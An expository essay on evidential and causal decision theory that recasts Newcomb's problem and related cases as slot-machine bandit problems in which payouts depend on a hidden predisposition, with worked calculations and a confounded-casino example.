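# Evidential expected utility in bandit problems where the payout depends on the agent's predisposition

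## Slot machines, predispositions and two kinds of expected utility

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is uncertain what her options will bring. In the simplest problems, the options pay the same whoever chooses. In others, an option's payout is correlated with some settled fact about the agent that also helps explain her choice. Evidential and causal decision theory, the two best-known theories of rational choice, can then recommend opposite choices.

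A player gets one pull on one of two slot machines, Left or Right. The night before, a technician finds out which machine she is disposed to choose and sets the payouts accordingly. If she is disposed to choose Left, he sets Left to pay $100 and Right to pay $110. If she is disposed to choose Right, he sets Left to pay $20 and Right to pay $30. The payouts don't change after that. Half of all players have each disposition, and nine in ten of those who pull a given machine were disposed to choose it. The player knows all this, but she doesn't know which disposition she has.

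| | Disposed to choose Left | Disposed to choose Right |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls Left | $100 | $20 |
| Pulls Right | $110 | $30 |

Right pays $10 more than Left for either kind of player. But most people who pull Left get $100, while most who pull Right get $30.

Computer scientists call a choice between options with uncertain payouts, made once or repeatedly, a *bandit problem*. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, and the options are called *arms*. *Causal Bandits without prior knowledge using separating sets* (2020) briefly describes the usual version, in which the agent pulls an arm, collects its reward, and tries over many rounds to fall as little as possible short of what the best arm would have paid. In that version, the agent doesn't know how the machines work. The player choosing between Left and Right knows exactly how they work but doesn't know a fact about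 herself.

That fact is her *predisposition*, a hidden, already settled trait or state that influences which arm she chooses and correlates with what the arms pay. It is distinct from her *inclination*, the arm she is about to choose before she reflects, and from her final *choice*, the arm she actually pulls. Suppose she walks in leaning towards Left, thinks about the extra $10, and switches to Right. Her inclination was Left and her choice is Right, but her predisposition could be either, depending on what the technician looked for. If he went by first impulses, her predisposition is Left and she collects $110. If he noticed that she tends to lean Left and then switch after thinking about the extra $10, her predisposition is Right and she collects $30.

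So switching at the last moment does not by itself outwit anybody, and an agent can know their inclination without knowing their predisposition. Each problem has to specify how much the inclination reveals about the predisposition. Writers on causal inference make a similar distinction in different terms. In *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021), a gambler with a "natural predilection" for one of two machines asks what he would win if he acted differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an algorithm that keeps a separate record for each pair of intention and action.

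### Newcomb's problem as a single pull

The most famous problem of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which uses boxes instead of slot machines. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it in 1969. In the standard version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he predicted one-boxing and left it empty if he predicted two-boxing. She knows all of this except what he predicted.

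| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is a bandit problem with two arms and one pull. One-boxing corresponds to Left and two-boxing to Right. The second row pays a constant amount more than the first, here $1,000, and the big difference in money is between the columns. The predisposition is whatever the predictor based the prediction on. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a demon scans the agent's brain the night before, so the predisposition is a brain state. The *reliability* r is the probability that the predisposition matches the arm chosen. A prediction can fail because the predictor misread the agent or because the agent departed from a disposition that was read correctly, but the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

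*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) argues that problems with the same structure as Newcomb's problem are fairly common. The structure requires only a state of the world that the act does not cause but whose probability changes once one learns the act. For example, employers guess whether their staff are trustworthy, and spouses guess whether their partners are faithful. Such guesses are often much better than chance, and when the stakes are high enough, a predictor need not beat chance by much.

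### Predictors and common causes

A predictor is one way to tie the payout to the choice. A common cause can do it without anyone predicting anything. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Somebody hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and does her no harm whatever, but infected people are likelier to pet kittens, so petting is a sign of infection. An older version, which the textbook takes from the tobacco industry's defence of its product in the 1950s, has a gene that causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. (Smoking does cause cancer, which is why Everitt and colleagues prefer the kitten.)

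In statistics, an unobserved factor that influences both the choice and the payout is called a *confounder*. Drunkenness is one in a casino example from *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the machines pay partly according to whether the gambler is drunk. Strictly speaking, Newcomb's problem has a confounder too, since last night's brain state influences both the prediction and the choice. But a competent predictor tries to foresee the choice itself, whatever reasoning leads to it, so if the agent had been a different sort of reasoner last night, the predictor would probably have filled the box differently. The parasite affects the choice only by making the agent like cats. If she talks herself out of petting the kitten, her choice is probably not much evidence about her health, unless the parasite also interferes with that sort of reasoning. The two problems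 can have the same probabilities, but those probabilities need more explanation to be believable for a parasite than for a predictor.

Similarity between two people has the same effect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners decide whether to confess, and each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. If they are psychological twins who think alike, each prisoner's decision is evidence about the other's, which affects the payout, although they are in separate cells and cannot influence each other. With the textbook's numbers, each serves five years if both confess and one year if both keep silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves eight years. Given an 80% chance that both make the same choice, the average sentence is 4 years for a prisoner who confesses and 2.4 years for one who keeps silent.

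### Two ways to weight the payouts

That last comparison used the evidential method. Write a for an arm, s for a possible state of the world (here, a predisposition) and u(a, s) for the utility of pulling a when the state is s. Utility can simply be money in what follows. The *evidential expected utility* of an arm is

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

where P(s | a) is the probability of the state given that the agent chooses the arm. One goes through the states, multiplies the utility in each by how likely that state is among agents who choose this arm, and adds up. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 distinguished the two theories, took V to measure an act's value as news. A high V means that learning of the choice would be good news.

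For the player at the slot machines, V(Left) = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92, and V(Right) = 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 30 = 38. Evidential decision theory recommends Left. For Newcomb's problem with a reliability of 95%, the textbook's sums are

V(one box) = 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000

V(both boxes) = 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

and one-boxing wins by a wide margin, which it would lose only if the reliability came down almost to a coin toss.

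*Causal expected utility* uses probabilities that count only what the choice would bring about. When the choice has no influence on the states, that means leaving their probabilities as they were before she chose:

U(a) = Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

Evidential and causal expected utility differ only in that the first uses P(s | a) and the second uses P(s). As Everitt and colleagues describe the dispute, the causal theorist thinks that an act under her own control should not change her beliefs about things the act cannot affect. The evidential theorist replies that if people in one hidden state are more likely to perform the act than people in another, the act is information about the state, whether or not it affects the state. David Lewis, one of the founders of the causal theory, complained that the evidential rule amounts to "managing the news".

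The causal formula can give absurd results if the agent's action influences the states. In the textbook's example, a student divides the world into "will pass" and "won't pass". Not studying is more fun in either case, so the formula favours not studying, even though studying raises her chance of passing from 20% to 90%. With those chances taken into account, the textbook's utilities make studying worth 0.1 and not studying −0.6. To use unconditional probabilities, she needs states that studying doesn't affect, such as whether the exam is one that she would pass if she studied and fail if she didn't. Lewis built this requirement into his version of the theory by defining states as complete hypotheses about how everything the agent cares about does or does not depend causally on what she does now. The technician's two settings are small hypotheses of this kind, since each determines what Left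 and Right would pay.

Causal inference has a notation for the same idea. Everitt and colleagues start from a model in which the hidden state s influences both the act a and the outcome e, so that the joint probability splits into three factors:

P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

The operation *do(a)* sets the act from outside, as if somebody gripped the player's wrist and pulled Left with it. It deletes the middle factor, which describes how the predisposition leads to the act, and substitutes a wherever it still occurs. Summing the remaining product, P(s) · P(e | s, a), over the states gives the causal formula. Because the forced pull is no evidence of what the player was disposed to do, the probability that the technician set the machines to $100 and $110 stays at one half. Ordinary conditioning instead selects the players who pulled Left of their own accord, and for nine in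 ten of them the technician set the machines to those amounts.

The two procedures often agree. *Causal Bandits* (2016) studies a problem where they do, with a farming example in which temperature is one of several independent influences on a reward. Each influence is linked to the reward only by direct causation, with no confounder, so setting the temperature and merely observing it give the same prediction, P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | X). Evidential and causal theorists therefore agree in this case.

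When the payout depends on a predisposition, evidential and causal expected utility differ, as the table below shows. The causal column uses equal prior probabilities for the hidden states. In the kitten problem, petting the kitten adds 1 to the agent's utility and infection subtracts 10, and 80% of infected agents pet the kitten, compared with 20% of healthy ones.

| | Evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|
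| Left | 92 | 60 |
| Right | 38 | 70 |
| One box | 950,000 | 500,000 |
| Both boxes | 51,000 | 501,000 |
| Pet the kitten | −7 | −4 |
| Leave it alone | −2 | −5 |

(The appendix of Everitt and colleagues mistakenly gives the causal value of two-boxing as 500,500, but their later table has the correct figure, 501,000.) The even odds are only for convenience. If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing has a causal value of 1,000,000p and two-boxing 1,000,000p + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every p.

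The causal values depend on how one draws the model. In a simpler model without the technician, Left pays $100 nine times in ten and $20 otherwise, while Right pays $30 nine times in ten and $110 otherwise. The frequencies observed when players choose for themselves are the same as before, and so are the evidential values. But do(a) no longer has a hidden state to cut the act off from, so the causal values become 92 and 38, the same as the evidential ones. Everitt and colleagues prove the general result and say that how to divide uncertainty between the hidden state and chance is an open question. For the slot machines, the right division is clear enough because the example specifies what the technician did.

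### Fixed offers

Now suppose that the technician stops studying people and sets the machines to $20 and $30 for everybody. Call this a *fixed offer*: a payout schedule that stays the same whatever the agent's predisposition. Her choice no longer carries any information about the payouts, both formulas recommend Right, and nobody has anything to argue about. The same happens if he fixes the machines at $100 and $110. Likewise two-boxing beats one-boxing whether the million is there for everybody or for nobody, and petting beats not petting whether everybody is infected or nobody is. (If the technician's two settings ranked the machines differently, one would have to say which setting, or which mixture of them, to hold fixed.)

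Evidential decision theory *overturns the fixed-offer ranking* in all three problems, meaning that it ranks an arm above one that would be better under a fixed offer. This differs from *going against one's inclination*, which means choosing an arm other than the one the agent was about to choose. A player who leans towards Left and follows evidential decision theory pulls Left, so she overturns the ranking without going against her inclination. If she is then persuaded by the causal argument to pull Right, she goes against her inclination but leaves the ranking as it was. To do both, a player must start out leaning Right and then pull Left.

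In the kitten example, the tempting act is also the one that would be better under a fixed offer, so it is easy to confuse the two properties, and the evidential advice always looks like self-denial. In the slot machine example, neither Left nor Right is tempting.

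## How the evidential calculation ranks the options

The slot machine, Newcomb and kitten cases all use the same arithmetic, which is easier to follow with rounder numbers. In the *bonus problem*, an invented illustration, both arms pay a jackpot of 100 if the agent was predisposed to arm 1, and neither pays it if she was predisposed to arm 2. Arm 2 pays an extra 10 in either case.

| | Predisposed to arm 1 | Predisposed to arm 2 |
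|---|---|---|
| Pulls arm 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Pulls arm 2 | 110 | 10 |

Arm 2 pays 10 more than arm 1 under any fixed offer. If everybody gets the jackpot, arm 2 pays 110 and arm 1 pays 100. If nobody does, arm 2 pays 10 and arm 1 pays 0. If a coin toss decides whether the jackpot is there, arm 2 averages 60 and arm 1 averages 50.

Now let the jackpot depend on the predisposition, with r = 0.8 for both arms. Out of every 100 agents who pull arm 1, 80 collect 100 and 20 collect nothing. Out of every 100 who pull arm 2, 20 collect 110 and 80 collect 10. So

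V(arm 1) = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80

V(arm 2) = 0.2 × 110 + 0.8 × 10 = 30

and evidential decision theory recommends arm 1, which is the worse arm under every fixed offer. (The kitten problem is this problem on another scale. Multiply its utilities by 10 and add 100, and leaving the kitten alone becomes arm 1 while petting it becomes arm 2. The evidential values of −2 and −7 turn into 80 and 30.)

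### How reliable the correlation has to be

Write M for the jackpot and b for the bonus. An agent who pulls arm 1 gets M with probability r. An agent who pulls arm 2 gets M with probability 1 − r, and b regardless. Therefore

V(arm 1) − V(arm 2) = rM − [(1 − r)M + b] = (2r − 1)M − b

Arm 1 has the higher evidential expected utility exactly when (2r − 1)M > b, or equivalently when r > 1/2 + b/(2M). With a jackpot of 100 and a bonus of 10, the reliability r must exceed 0.55. With Newcomb's jackpot of 1,000,000 and bonus of 1,000, it must exceed 0.5005.

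Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, arrived at the same threshold of 0.5005. He argued that a fellow prisoner can serve as Newcomb's predictor, and the low threshold helped his argument because another person in the same predicament is usually a rather poor replica of oneself. He notes that below the threshold, both theories recommend taking the thousand. A bigger bonus raises the threshold, and once b is as large as M, no reliability is high enough to favour arm 1.

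Richard Jeffrey, who set out the evidential theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), later stated the threshold as a difference between two probabilities. In the chapter *Decision*, he writes that one-boxing wins if the probability of an empty box is more than 0.001 higher given two-boxing than given one-boxing. He also considers a Prisoner's Dilemma with utilities of 0, 1, 10 and 11, which are the payouts of the bonus problem divided by ten. In that case, the agent is indifferent when the difference is 0.1, or r = 0.55.

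Jeffrey regards the predictor's near-perfect record as a distraction. The low threshold shows that the evidential case for one-boxing doesn't depend on infallible prediction. This is easy to miss when r is 1, because two of the four cells in Newcomb's table then have probability zero and the choice seems to be between a million and a thousand.

He illustrates this with an urn that holds tickets marked "1" and "2" in an unknown proportion. The agent's choice and the prediction are two independent draws from it. Suppose the agent initially thinks every proportion is equally likely. If she draws a "2", she learns something about the urn, and the probability that the predictor also drew a "2" is then two thirds. Even though the predictor has not studied the agent, r = 2/3 gives one-boxing an evidential value of about 666,667 and two-boxing about 334,333.

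The low threshold can also make evidential advice look too cautious. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version of the smoking example with a lesion in place of the gene. People with the lesion get a fatal cancer 99% of the time, and people without it 1% of the time. Smoking is worth 1,000 and avoiding the cancer is worth 1,000,000. With those numbers, the evidential formula advises against smoking if the lesion is about a tenth of a percentage point more common among smokers than among nonsmokers. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against the evidential theory, since the agent gives up a sure 1,000 without reducing her risk of cancer.

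The effect of reliability on the bonus problem looks like this:

| r | V(arm 1) | V(arm 2) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 90 | −70 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| 0.55 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

At r = 0.5 the jackpot is equally likely whichever arm the agent pulls, so arm 2 has the higher expected utility by exactly the bonus, as it would under a fixed offer.

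At r = 0.2 the correlation is reversed. This could happen if the technician went by first impulses and most players talked themselves out of theirs. Pulling arm 2 would then be a good sign about the jackpot as well as a way to get the bonus, and arm 2 would beat arm 1 by 70 instead of 10. So a correlation between choice and payout overturns the fixed-offer ranking only if it favours the arm that would otherwise be worse, and by enough to outweigh that arm's disadvantage.

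The two arms needn't be equally reliable signs. Let r₁ be the probability that an agent who pulls arm 1 was predisposed to arm 1, and r₂ the corresponding probability for arm 2. Then

V(arm 1) − V(arm 2) = (r₁ + r₂ − 1)M − b

and only the sum of the reliabilities matters. (Lewis accordingly states his threshold for their average.) Suppose that r₁ = 0.95 and r₂ = 0.1. Nearly everybody who pulls arm 1 gets the jackpot, but so do 90% of those who pull arm 2, and arm 2 wins by 100 to 95. Now suppose that r₁ = 0.3 and r₂ = 0.9. Most of those who pull arm 1 go home with nothing. Yet arm 1 wins by 30 to 20, because the jackpot turns up three times as often among them as among those who pull arm 2.

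The quantity r₁ + r₂ − 1 is the probability of the jackpot given arm 1 minus its probability given arm 2. It is zero when the reliabilities add up to 1, for instance at 0.3 and 0.7, and the choice of arm then gives no information about the jackpot. A reliability of one half is the point of no information only when both arms have the same reliability.

The formula gives no answer if the agent is already certain that she will pull arm 2, because calculating any probability given that she pulls arm 1 would require dividing by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares say that evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing except in this case.

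### A sure payout against a risky one

Unlike the bonus problem, the *sure-payout problem* has no arm that pays more regardless of the agent's predisposition. The sure arm pays 40, and the risky arm pays 100 if the agent was predisposed to choose it and nothing otherwise.

| | Predisposed to the risky arm | Predisposed to the sure arm |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls the risky arm | 100 | 0 |
| Pulls the sure arm | 40 | 40 |

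Let the prior probability of a predisposition to the risky arm be 0.3. The matching fixed offer is a machine that pays 100 with probability 0.3 to anyone who pulls it. Its average payout is 30, which is less than 40, so the sure arm is better. But suppose that r = 0.8. Then an agent who pulls the risky arm was probably predisposed to it, and the evidential values are

V(risky) = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80

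V(sure) = 40

The ranking has flipped again.

If few agents pull the risky arm, 80% of those who pull it can be predisposed to it even though only 30% of all agents are. Suppose 10 out of 60 agents pull the risky arm, and 8 of them were predisposed to it. The other 50 pull the sure arm, although 10 of them were predisposed to the risky one. Then 18 of the 60 agents, or 30%, were predisposed to the risky arm. The reliability is 0.8 for both arms, since the predisposition matches the choice for 8 of the 10 agents who pull the risky arm and 40 of the 50 who pull the sure one.

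The sure arm pays 40 to everyone, so its reliability doesn't affect its value. The risky arm ranks higher whenever more than 40% of those who pull it were predisposed to it. If the figure is 50%, the risky arm is worth 50 and still ranks higher, because pulling it raises the probability of the good predisposition from 0.3 to 0.5. Pulling it would give no information about the predisposition only if the figure were 30%.

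A reversed correlation can change the ranking here too, in the opposite direction. With the prior raised to 0.6, the risky arm is worth 60 under a fixed offer and beats the sure 40. But if only 30% of those who pull the risky arm were predisposed to it, its evidential value is 30 and the evidential theory recommends the sure arm.

### Dominance

One option *dominates* another if it does better in every state. In the bonus problem, arm 2 dominates arm 1, since 110 is more than 100 and 10 is more than 0. Arm 2 is therefore better under a fixed offer, however probable each predisposition is. In the sure-payout problem, neither arm dominates. The risky arm is better by 60 for an agent who was predisposed to it and worse by 40 for anyone else, so it ranks higher under a fixed offer only if the prior probability of that predisposition is above 0.4. The causal verdict can therefore shift if the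 agent changes her mind about her predisposition while she deliberates.

An evidentialist can recommend arm 1 even if arm 2 dominates it, because dominance is a safe guide only if the states are independent of the acts. In the exam example, not studying dominated studying but was still bad advice, because studying made passing more likely. The textbook's chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* traces the whole disagreement between the two theories to what "independent" means. Causal theorists require that the act not influence the state, while evidentialists require that the probability of the state stay the same whichever act one supposes.

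The predispositions in the bonus problem are independent of the pull in the causal sense only. An evidentialist who wants states that meet her own requirement can redraw the table:

| | Predisposition matches the pull (0.8) | Predisposition differs from the pull (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls arm 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Pulls arm 2 | 10 | 110 |

A match has probability 0.8 whichever arm she pulls. Neither arm dominates in this table, and the plain weighted averages are 80 and 30, as before. A causal theorist will object that these states depend on the act, because the predisposition is already settled and pulling the other arm would turn a match into a mismatch. According to the chapter, each camp accuses the other of the student's mistake.

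### The fixed-offer part and the news part

An arm's evidential value is the sum of what it would be worth under a fixed offer and an adjustment for what choosing it reveals:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s) + Σₛ [P(s | a) − P(s)] · u(a, s)

The sum with P(s) is the *fixed-offer part*, the average payout if everyone faced the states with their prior probabilities. In these problems it equals the causal expected utility. The sum with the square brackets is the *news part*, which measures how much the average changes because choosing this arm makes some states more probable and others less.

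Suppose the two predispositions in the bonus problem are equally likely beforehand. Arm 1 then has a fixed-offer part of 50 and a news part of 30, for a total of 80. Arm 2 has 60 and −30, for a total of 30. Arm 1 is therefore 10 behind on the fixed-offer part but 60 ahead on the news part, which gives it a lead of 50. With a prior of 0.3, the two parts would be 30 and 50 for arm 1, and 40 and −10 for arm 2, but the differences between the arms would still be −10 and 60.

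In the other problems, too, the evidential theory recommends a different arm from the one that is better under a fixed offer. Each row below gives the value of the recommended arm minus the value of the other arm.

| | Difference in V | Fixed-offer part | News part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus problem, r = 0.8 | 50 | −10 | 60 |
| Sure-payout problem, r = 0.8 | 40 | −10 | 50 |
| Left and Right, r = 0.9 | 54 | −10 | 64 |
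| Newcomb's problem, r = 0.95 | 899,000 | −1,000 | 900,000 |

In the sure-payout problem, all of the news part comes from the risky arm. Pulling the sure arm is bad news, since it lowers the probability that the agent has the good predisposition from 0.3 to 0.2, but this doesn't change the arm's evidential value because it pays 40 either way. Evidence about the agent's predisposition affects the evidential value of a choice only if the chosen arm's payout depends on that predisposition.

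Causal diagrams also show the split. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) draws Newcomb's problem with the agent's predisposition as a confounder. Arrows run from the predisposition to the decision and the prediction, and from the decision and the prediction to the payout. One route from the decision to the payout is the direct arrow, which carries the extra thousand. The other, which statisticians call a *back-door path*, goes backwards from the decision to the predisposition and then forwards through the prediction. Conditioning on the decision leaves both routes open, while do(x) closes the back door and leaves only the thousand.

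The same diagram shows why an evidential agent does not always one-box. MacDermott and colleagues also consider a version in which both boxes are transparent. Once the agent sees whether the million is there, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, so the news part drops to zero and the evidential theory recommends taking both boxes. Similarly, in the bonus problem, an agent who could see whether the jackpot was present would pull arm 2 on either theory.

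### Why an evidentialist counts the news

A causal theorist can accept every figure in the last table and still ignore the news column, arguing that nothing the agent does now will put the jackpot there. Weirich (2015), in a review of Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes the dispute as a choice between efficacious options and auspicious ones. Why would anyone prefer the auspicious option when the two differ?

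Jeffrey starts from the idea that people have preferences about all sorts of propositions, including ones they can't affect, such as that tomorrow will be sunny. He defines the *desirability* of a proposition A as the utility one expects given that A is true, E(u | A). An act is a proposition that the agent can make true, such as "I pull arm 1", so the same definition applies to acts. In the bonus problem, the desirability of "I pull arm 1" is 80 and that of "I pull arm 2" is 30.

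Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, turns this into a rule: "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." Ahmed defines the *news value* of a proposition as how much one wants it to be true, so following the rule does not mean seeking reassurance. An agent who cares only about money wants the jackpot itself, and if she pulls arm 1, she should expect to have 80 afterwards. *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory*, a tutorial based on Jeffrey and Ahmed, explains how news value relates to the formula. Learning that one performs an act changes the probabilities of the outcomes one cares about, so one should be exactly as pleased to learn of the act as to learn of those new probabilities.

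The textbook chapter bases its argument for treating acts this way on the rule that a proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by the probability of each way given the proposition. "I pull arm 1" can be true with the jackpot, worth 100, or without it, worth 0. Given the pull, those possibilities have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the average is 80, which is also the evidential expected utility. Even causal theorists tend to accept this averaging rule, but then they have to say that a rational agent sometimes chooses an act she finds less desirable than another available act, which is implausible on its face according to the chapter.

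This counts against the causal theory, but not decisively. A causal theorist can agree that "I pull arm 1" is the more desirable proposition but deny that choosing well means making the most desirable proposition true. She will probably add that Jeffrey designed his notion of desirability to cover the weather as well as acts, so it is unsurprising that it sometimes gives poor guidance about acts. The argument persuades only those who already think that preference and choice should match this closely.

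Ahmed's case doesn't depend on that link alone. He points out that an option can indicate an outcome by causing it or by merely being a symptom of it, and evidential decision theory gives both kinds of indication the same weight. Nobody objects when the student with the exam bases her decision on her chances of passing given each act. If the same chances came from a common cause of studying and passing, an evidentialist would still use them. A causal theorist needs a reason not to, and Ahmed thinks the usual reason rests on a flattering picture of the agent.

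In that picture, the agent's choice comes from a part of her that can intervene in the world without being subject to it. Her choice therefore can't be evidence of her predisposition, which belongs to the world. Ahmed thinks this is false, because decision-making is "as subject to external influence as your digestive processes". A choice has causes, like any other event, and is evidence of them. Jeffrey's formal framework already treats choices this way, since each of its possible worlds includes what the agent does along with the rest of nature.

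Ahmed is surely right that choices have causes and can therefore be evidence of them, but most causal theorists don't deny this. They can agree that 80% of agents who pull arm 1 were predisposed to it and still hold that, when deciding, an agent should consider only what the pull would cause. So his point refutes one bad reason for ignoring the news part, but causal theorists can still look for a better one.

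Another argument for the evidential calculation is its simplicity. The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* lists as one virtue of Jeffrey's theory that it uses no causal notions. The theory relies only on conditional probabilities, whether the act influences the state or merely correlates with it. The textbook chapter adds that probabilistic independence has an exact definition, while philosophers still argue about what causation is. An evidentialist also doesn't have to decide which of the two tables for the bonus problem has the right states, since both give her the same values.

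According to MacDermott and colleagues, one can estimate the quantities in the evidential formula by recording what similar agents choose and what they get when they face the same problem. Estimating the causal quantities requires an experiment that assigns choices at random, and in Newcomb's problem the experimenter would also have to make sure that the predictor couldn't foresee the assignment. A player with good records of the machines could therefore calculate V without knowing how the jackpot got there. But a player who already knows exactly what the technician did, as the player at Left and Right does, gains little from being able to leave that information out.

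Jeffrey did not end up recommending one-boxing. He reports in *Decision* that he once accepted two-boxing as correct, and he questions whether Newcomb's problem is a decision problem at all. He argues that the usual descriptions contain too much information. Specifying the probability of each state given each act, and of each act given each state, fixes the probability of the act, which is supposed to be still up to the agent. Something similar happens in the sure-payout problem, where a prior of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.8 for both arms imply that the agent will pull the risky arm with probability one sixth.

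Jeffrey holds that in a genuine decision, the probability of each state given each act stays constant while the agent deliberates, and conditional expected utility is then an adequate guide. He thinks this constancy fails in Newcomb's problem, because the probability of each act and each prediction given the hidden state stays constant there instead. The evidentialist who pulls arm 1 in the bonus problem therefore takes her measure of desirability from Jeffrey, but she has to rely on Ahmed for the advice to act on it in that problem.

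## A casino that pays according to the gambler's inclination

In the problems so far, the agent reasoned from how her final choice correlates with the payouts and did not use her inclination. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes the "Greedy Casino", where a gambler's inclination is the most useful thing she can know.

The casino has two slot machines, and its executives have discovered that they can predict which one a gambler will choose from whether she is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* retells the story with a psychological explanation. Sober gamblers are shy and prefer the quiet machine, while drunk gamblers prefer the one that blinks and makes noise. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and machine 1 is the blinking one half of the time, independently of whether the gambler is drunk.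 Sensors in the machines detect drunkenness, and the executives set a separate chance of winning for each combination.

| | Sober, machine 1 quiet | Sober, machine 1 blinking | Drunk, machine 1 quiet | Drunk, machine 1 blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 2 | Machine 1 |
| Chance of winning on machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Chance of winning on machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

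In every column, the gambler is inclined to play the worse machine. She knows which machine she is about to play, but not why. In the story, nobody records the lights or who is drunk, though anyone who tracked the lights could win 35% of the time by always playing the blinking machine. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so the average payout is the chance of winning.

### Following the inclination, tossing a coin, going against it

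Gamblers who play as they please follow their inclinations. One who pulls machine 1 is equally likely to be sober with machine 1 quiet or drunk with machine 1 blinking, so her chance of winning is

(0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15

The two middle columns give the same figure for gamblers who pull machine 2.

The law requires slot machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. To check, state inspectors recruit random players from the floor and pay them to play a machine chosen at random. A player whom the inspectors send to machine 1 is equally likely to be in any of the four columns, so she wins with probability

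(0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 0.30

and machine 2 gives 0.30 as well. The casino passes the inspection while paying its ordinary customers half the legal minimum.

Now suppose that a gambler notices which machine she is about to play and plays the other one. If she was inclined to machine 1, she is in the first or the last column, and machine 2 pays her

(0.50 + 0.40)/2 = 0.45

If the gambler was inclined to play machine 2, she also wins with probability 0.45 on machine 1, three times as often as if she had followed her inclination. Random assignment gives a win rate of 0.30, halfway between 0.15 and 0.45, because it sends half of the players to the machine they would have played anyway.

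A gambler who compares the machines without considering her inclination can't discover any of this, because both average 0.15 in the floor records and 0.30 in the inspectors' records. Bareinboim and colleagues report that standard learning algorithms, which look for a single best machine, do no better here than choosing by coin toss.

### Paradoxical Switching

Bareinboim and colleagues give a second payout table without ties, which they call Paradoxical Switching, because the ties in the first might look like an accident of the numbers. Drunkenness and the lights determine the gambler's inclination as before.

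| | Sober, machine 1 quiet | Sober, machine 1 blinking | Drunk, machine 1 quiet | Drunk, machine 1 blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 2 | Machine 1 |
| Chance of winning on machine 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Chance of winning on machine 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Gamblers who play as they please win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% of the time on machine 2. Under random assignment, machine 1 averages 0.35 and machine 2 averages 0.375. So machine 1 looks much better on the floor, and machine 2 looks slightly better in the experiment. Grouping the gamblers by inclination explains both results:

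| | Inclined to machine 1 | Inclined to machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plays machine 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Plays machine 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Gamblers inclined to machine 1 win more often than the others on either machine, so machine 1 has a good record because of who plays it. The paper gives a medical example of the same bias. Doctors prescribe an expensive drug mostly to wealthy patients, who are better nourished and would have recovered without it, so the drug's record makes it look more effective than it is.

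Each group would do better on the other machine. Gamblers inclined to machine 1 win 40% of the time on it but would win 60% on machine 2, and those inclined to machine 2 win 15% on it but would win 30% on machine 1. A gambler who relies on the floor averages plays machine 1, which is the better choice only if she was inclined to machine 2. One who relies on the experiment plays machine 2, which is better only if she was inclined to machine 1. Across all gamblers, following the inclination wins 27.5% of the time, always playing machine 1 wins 35%, always playing machine 2 wins 37.5%, and going against the inclination wins 45%.

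Bareinboim and colleagues discuss neither Newcomb's problem nor evidential decision theory, so the following comparison is not theirs. Suppose that an evidentialist knows the payout table but ignores her inclination, and assumes that her choice is as informative about the hidden state as other gamblers' choices are. The matching fixed offer is a pair of machines that pick one of the four columns at random and ignore the gambler. The split into a fixed-offer part and a news part is then:

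| | Evidential value | Fixed-offer part | News part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Machine 2 | 0.15 | 0.375 | −0.225 |
| Difference | 0.25 | −0.025 | 0.275 |

Machine 1 is worse than machine 2 by 0.025 under the fixed offer but better by 0.25 in evidential value. Most of the change comes from machine 2, because choosing it is a sign of being in one of the two middle columns, where it pays badly. In the Greedy Casino, the news part is −0.15 for both machines, so it cancels out when the machines are compared.

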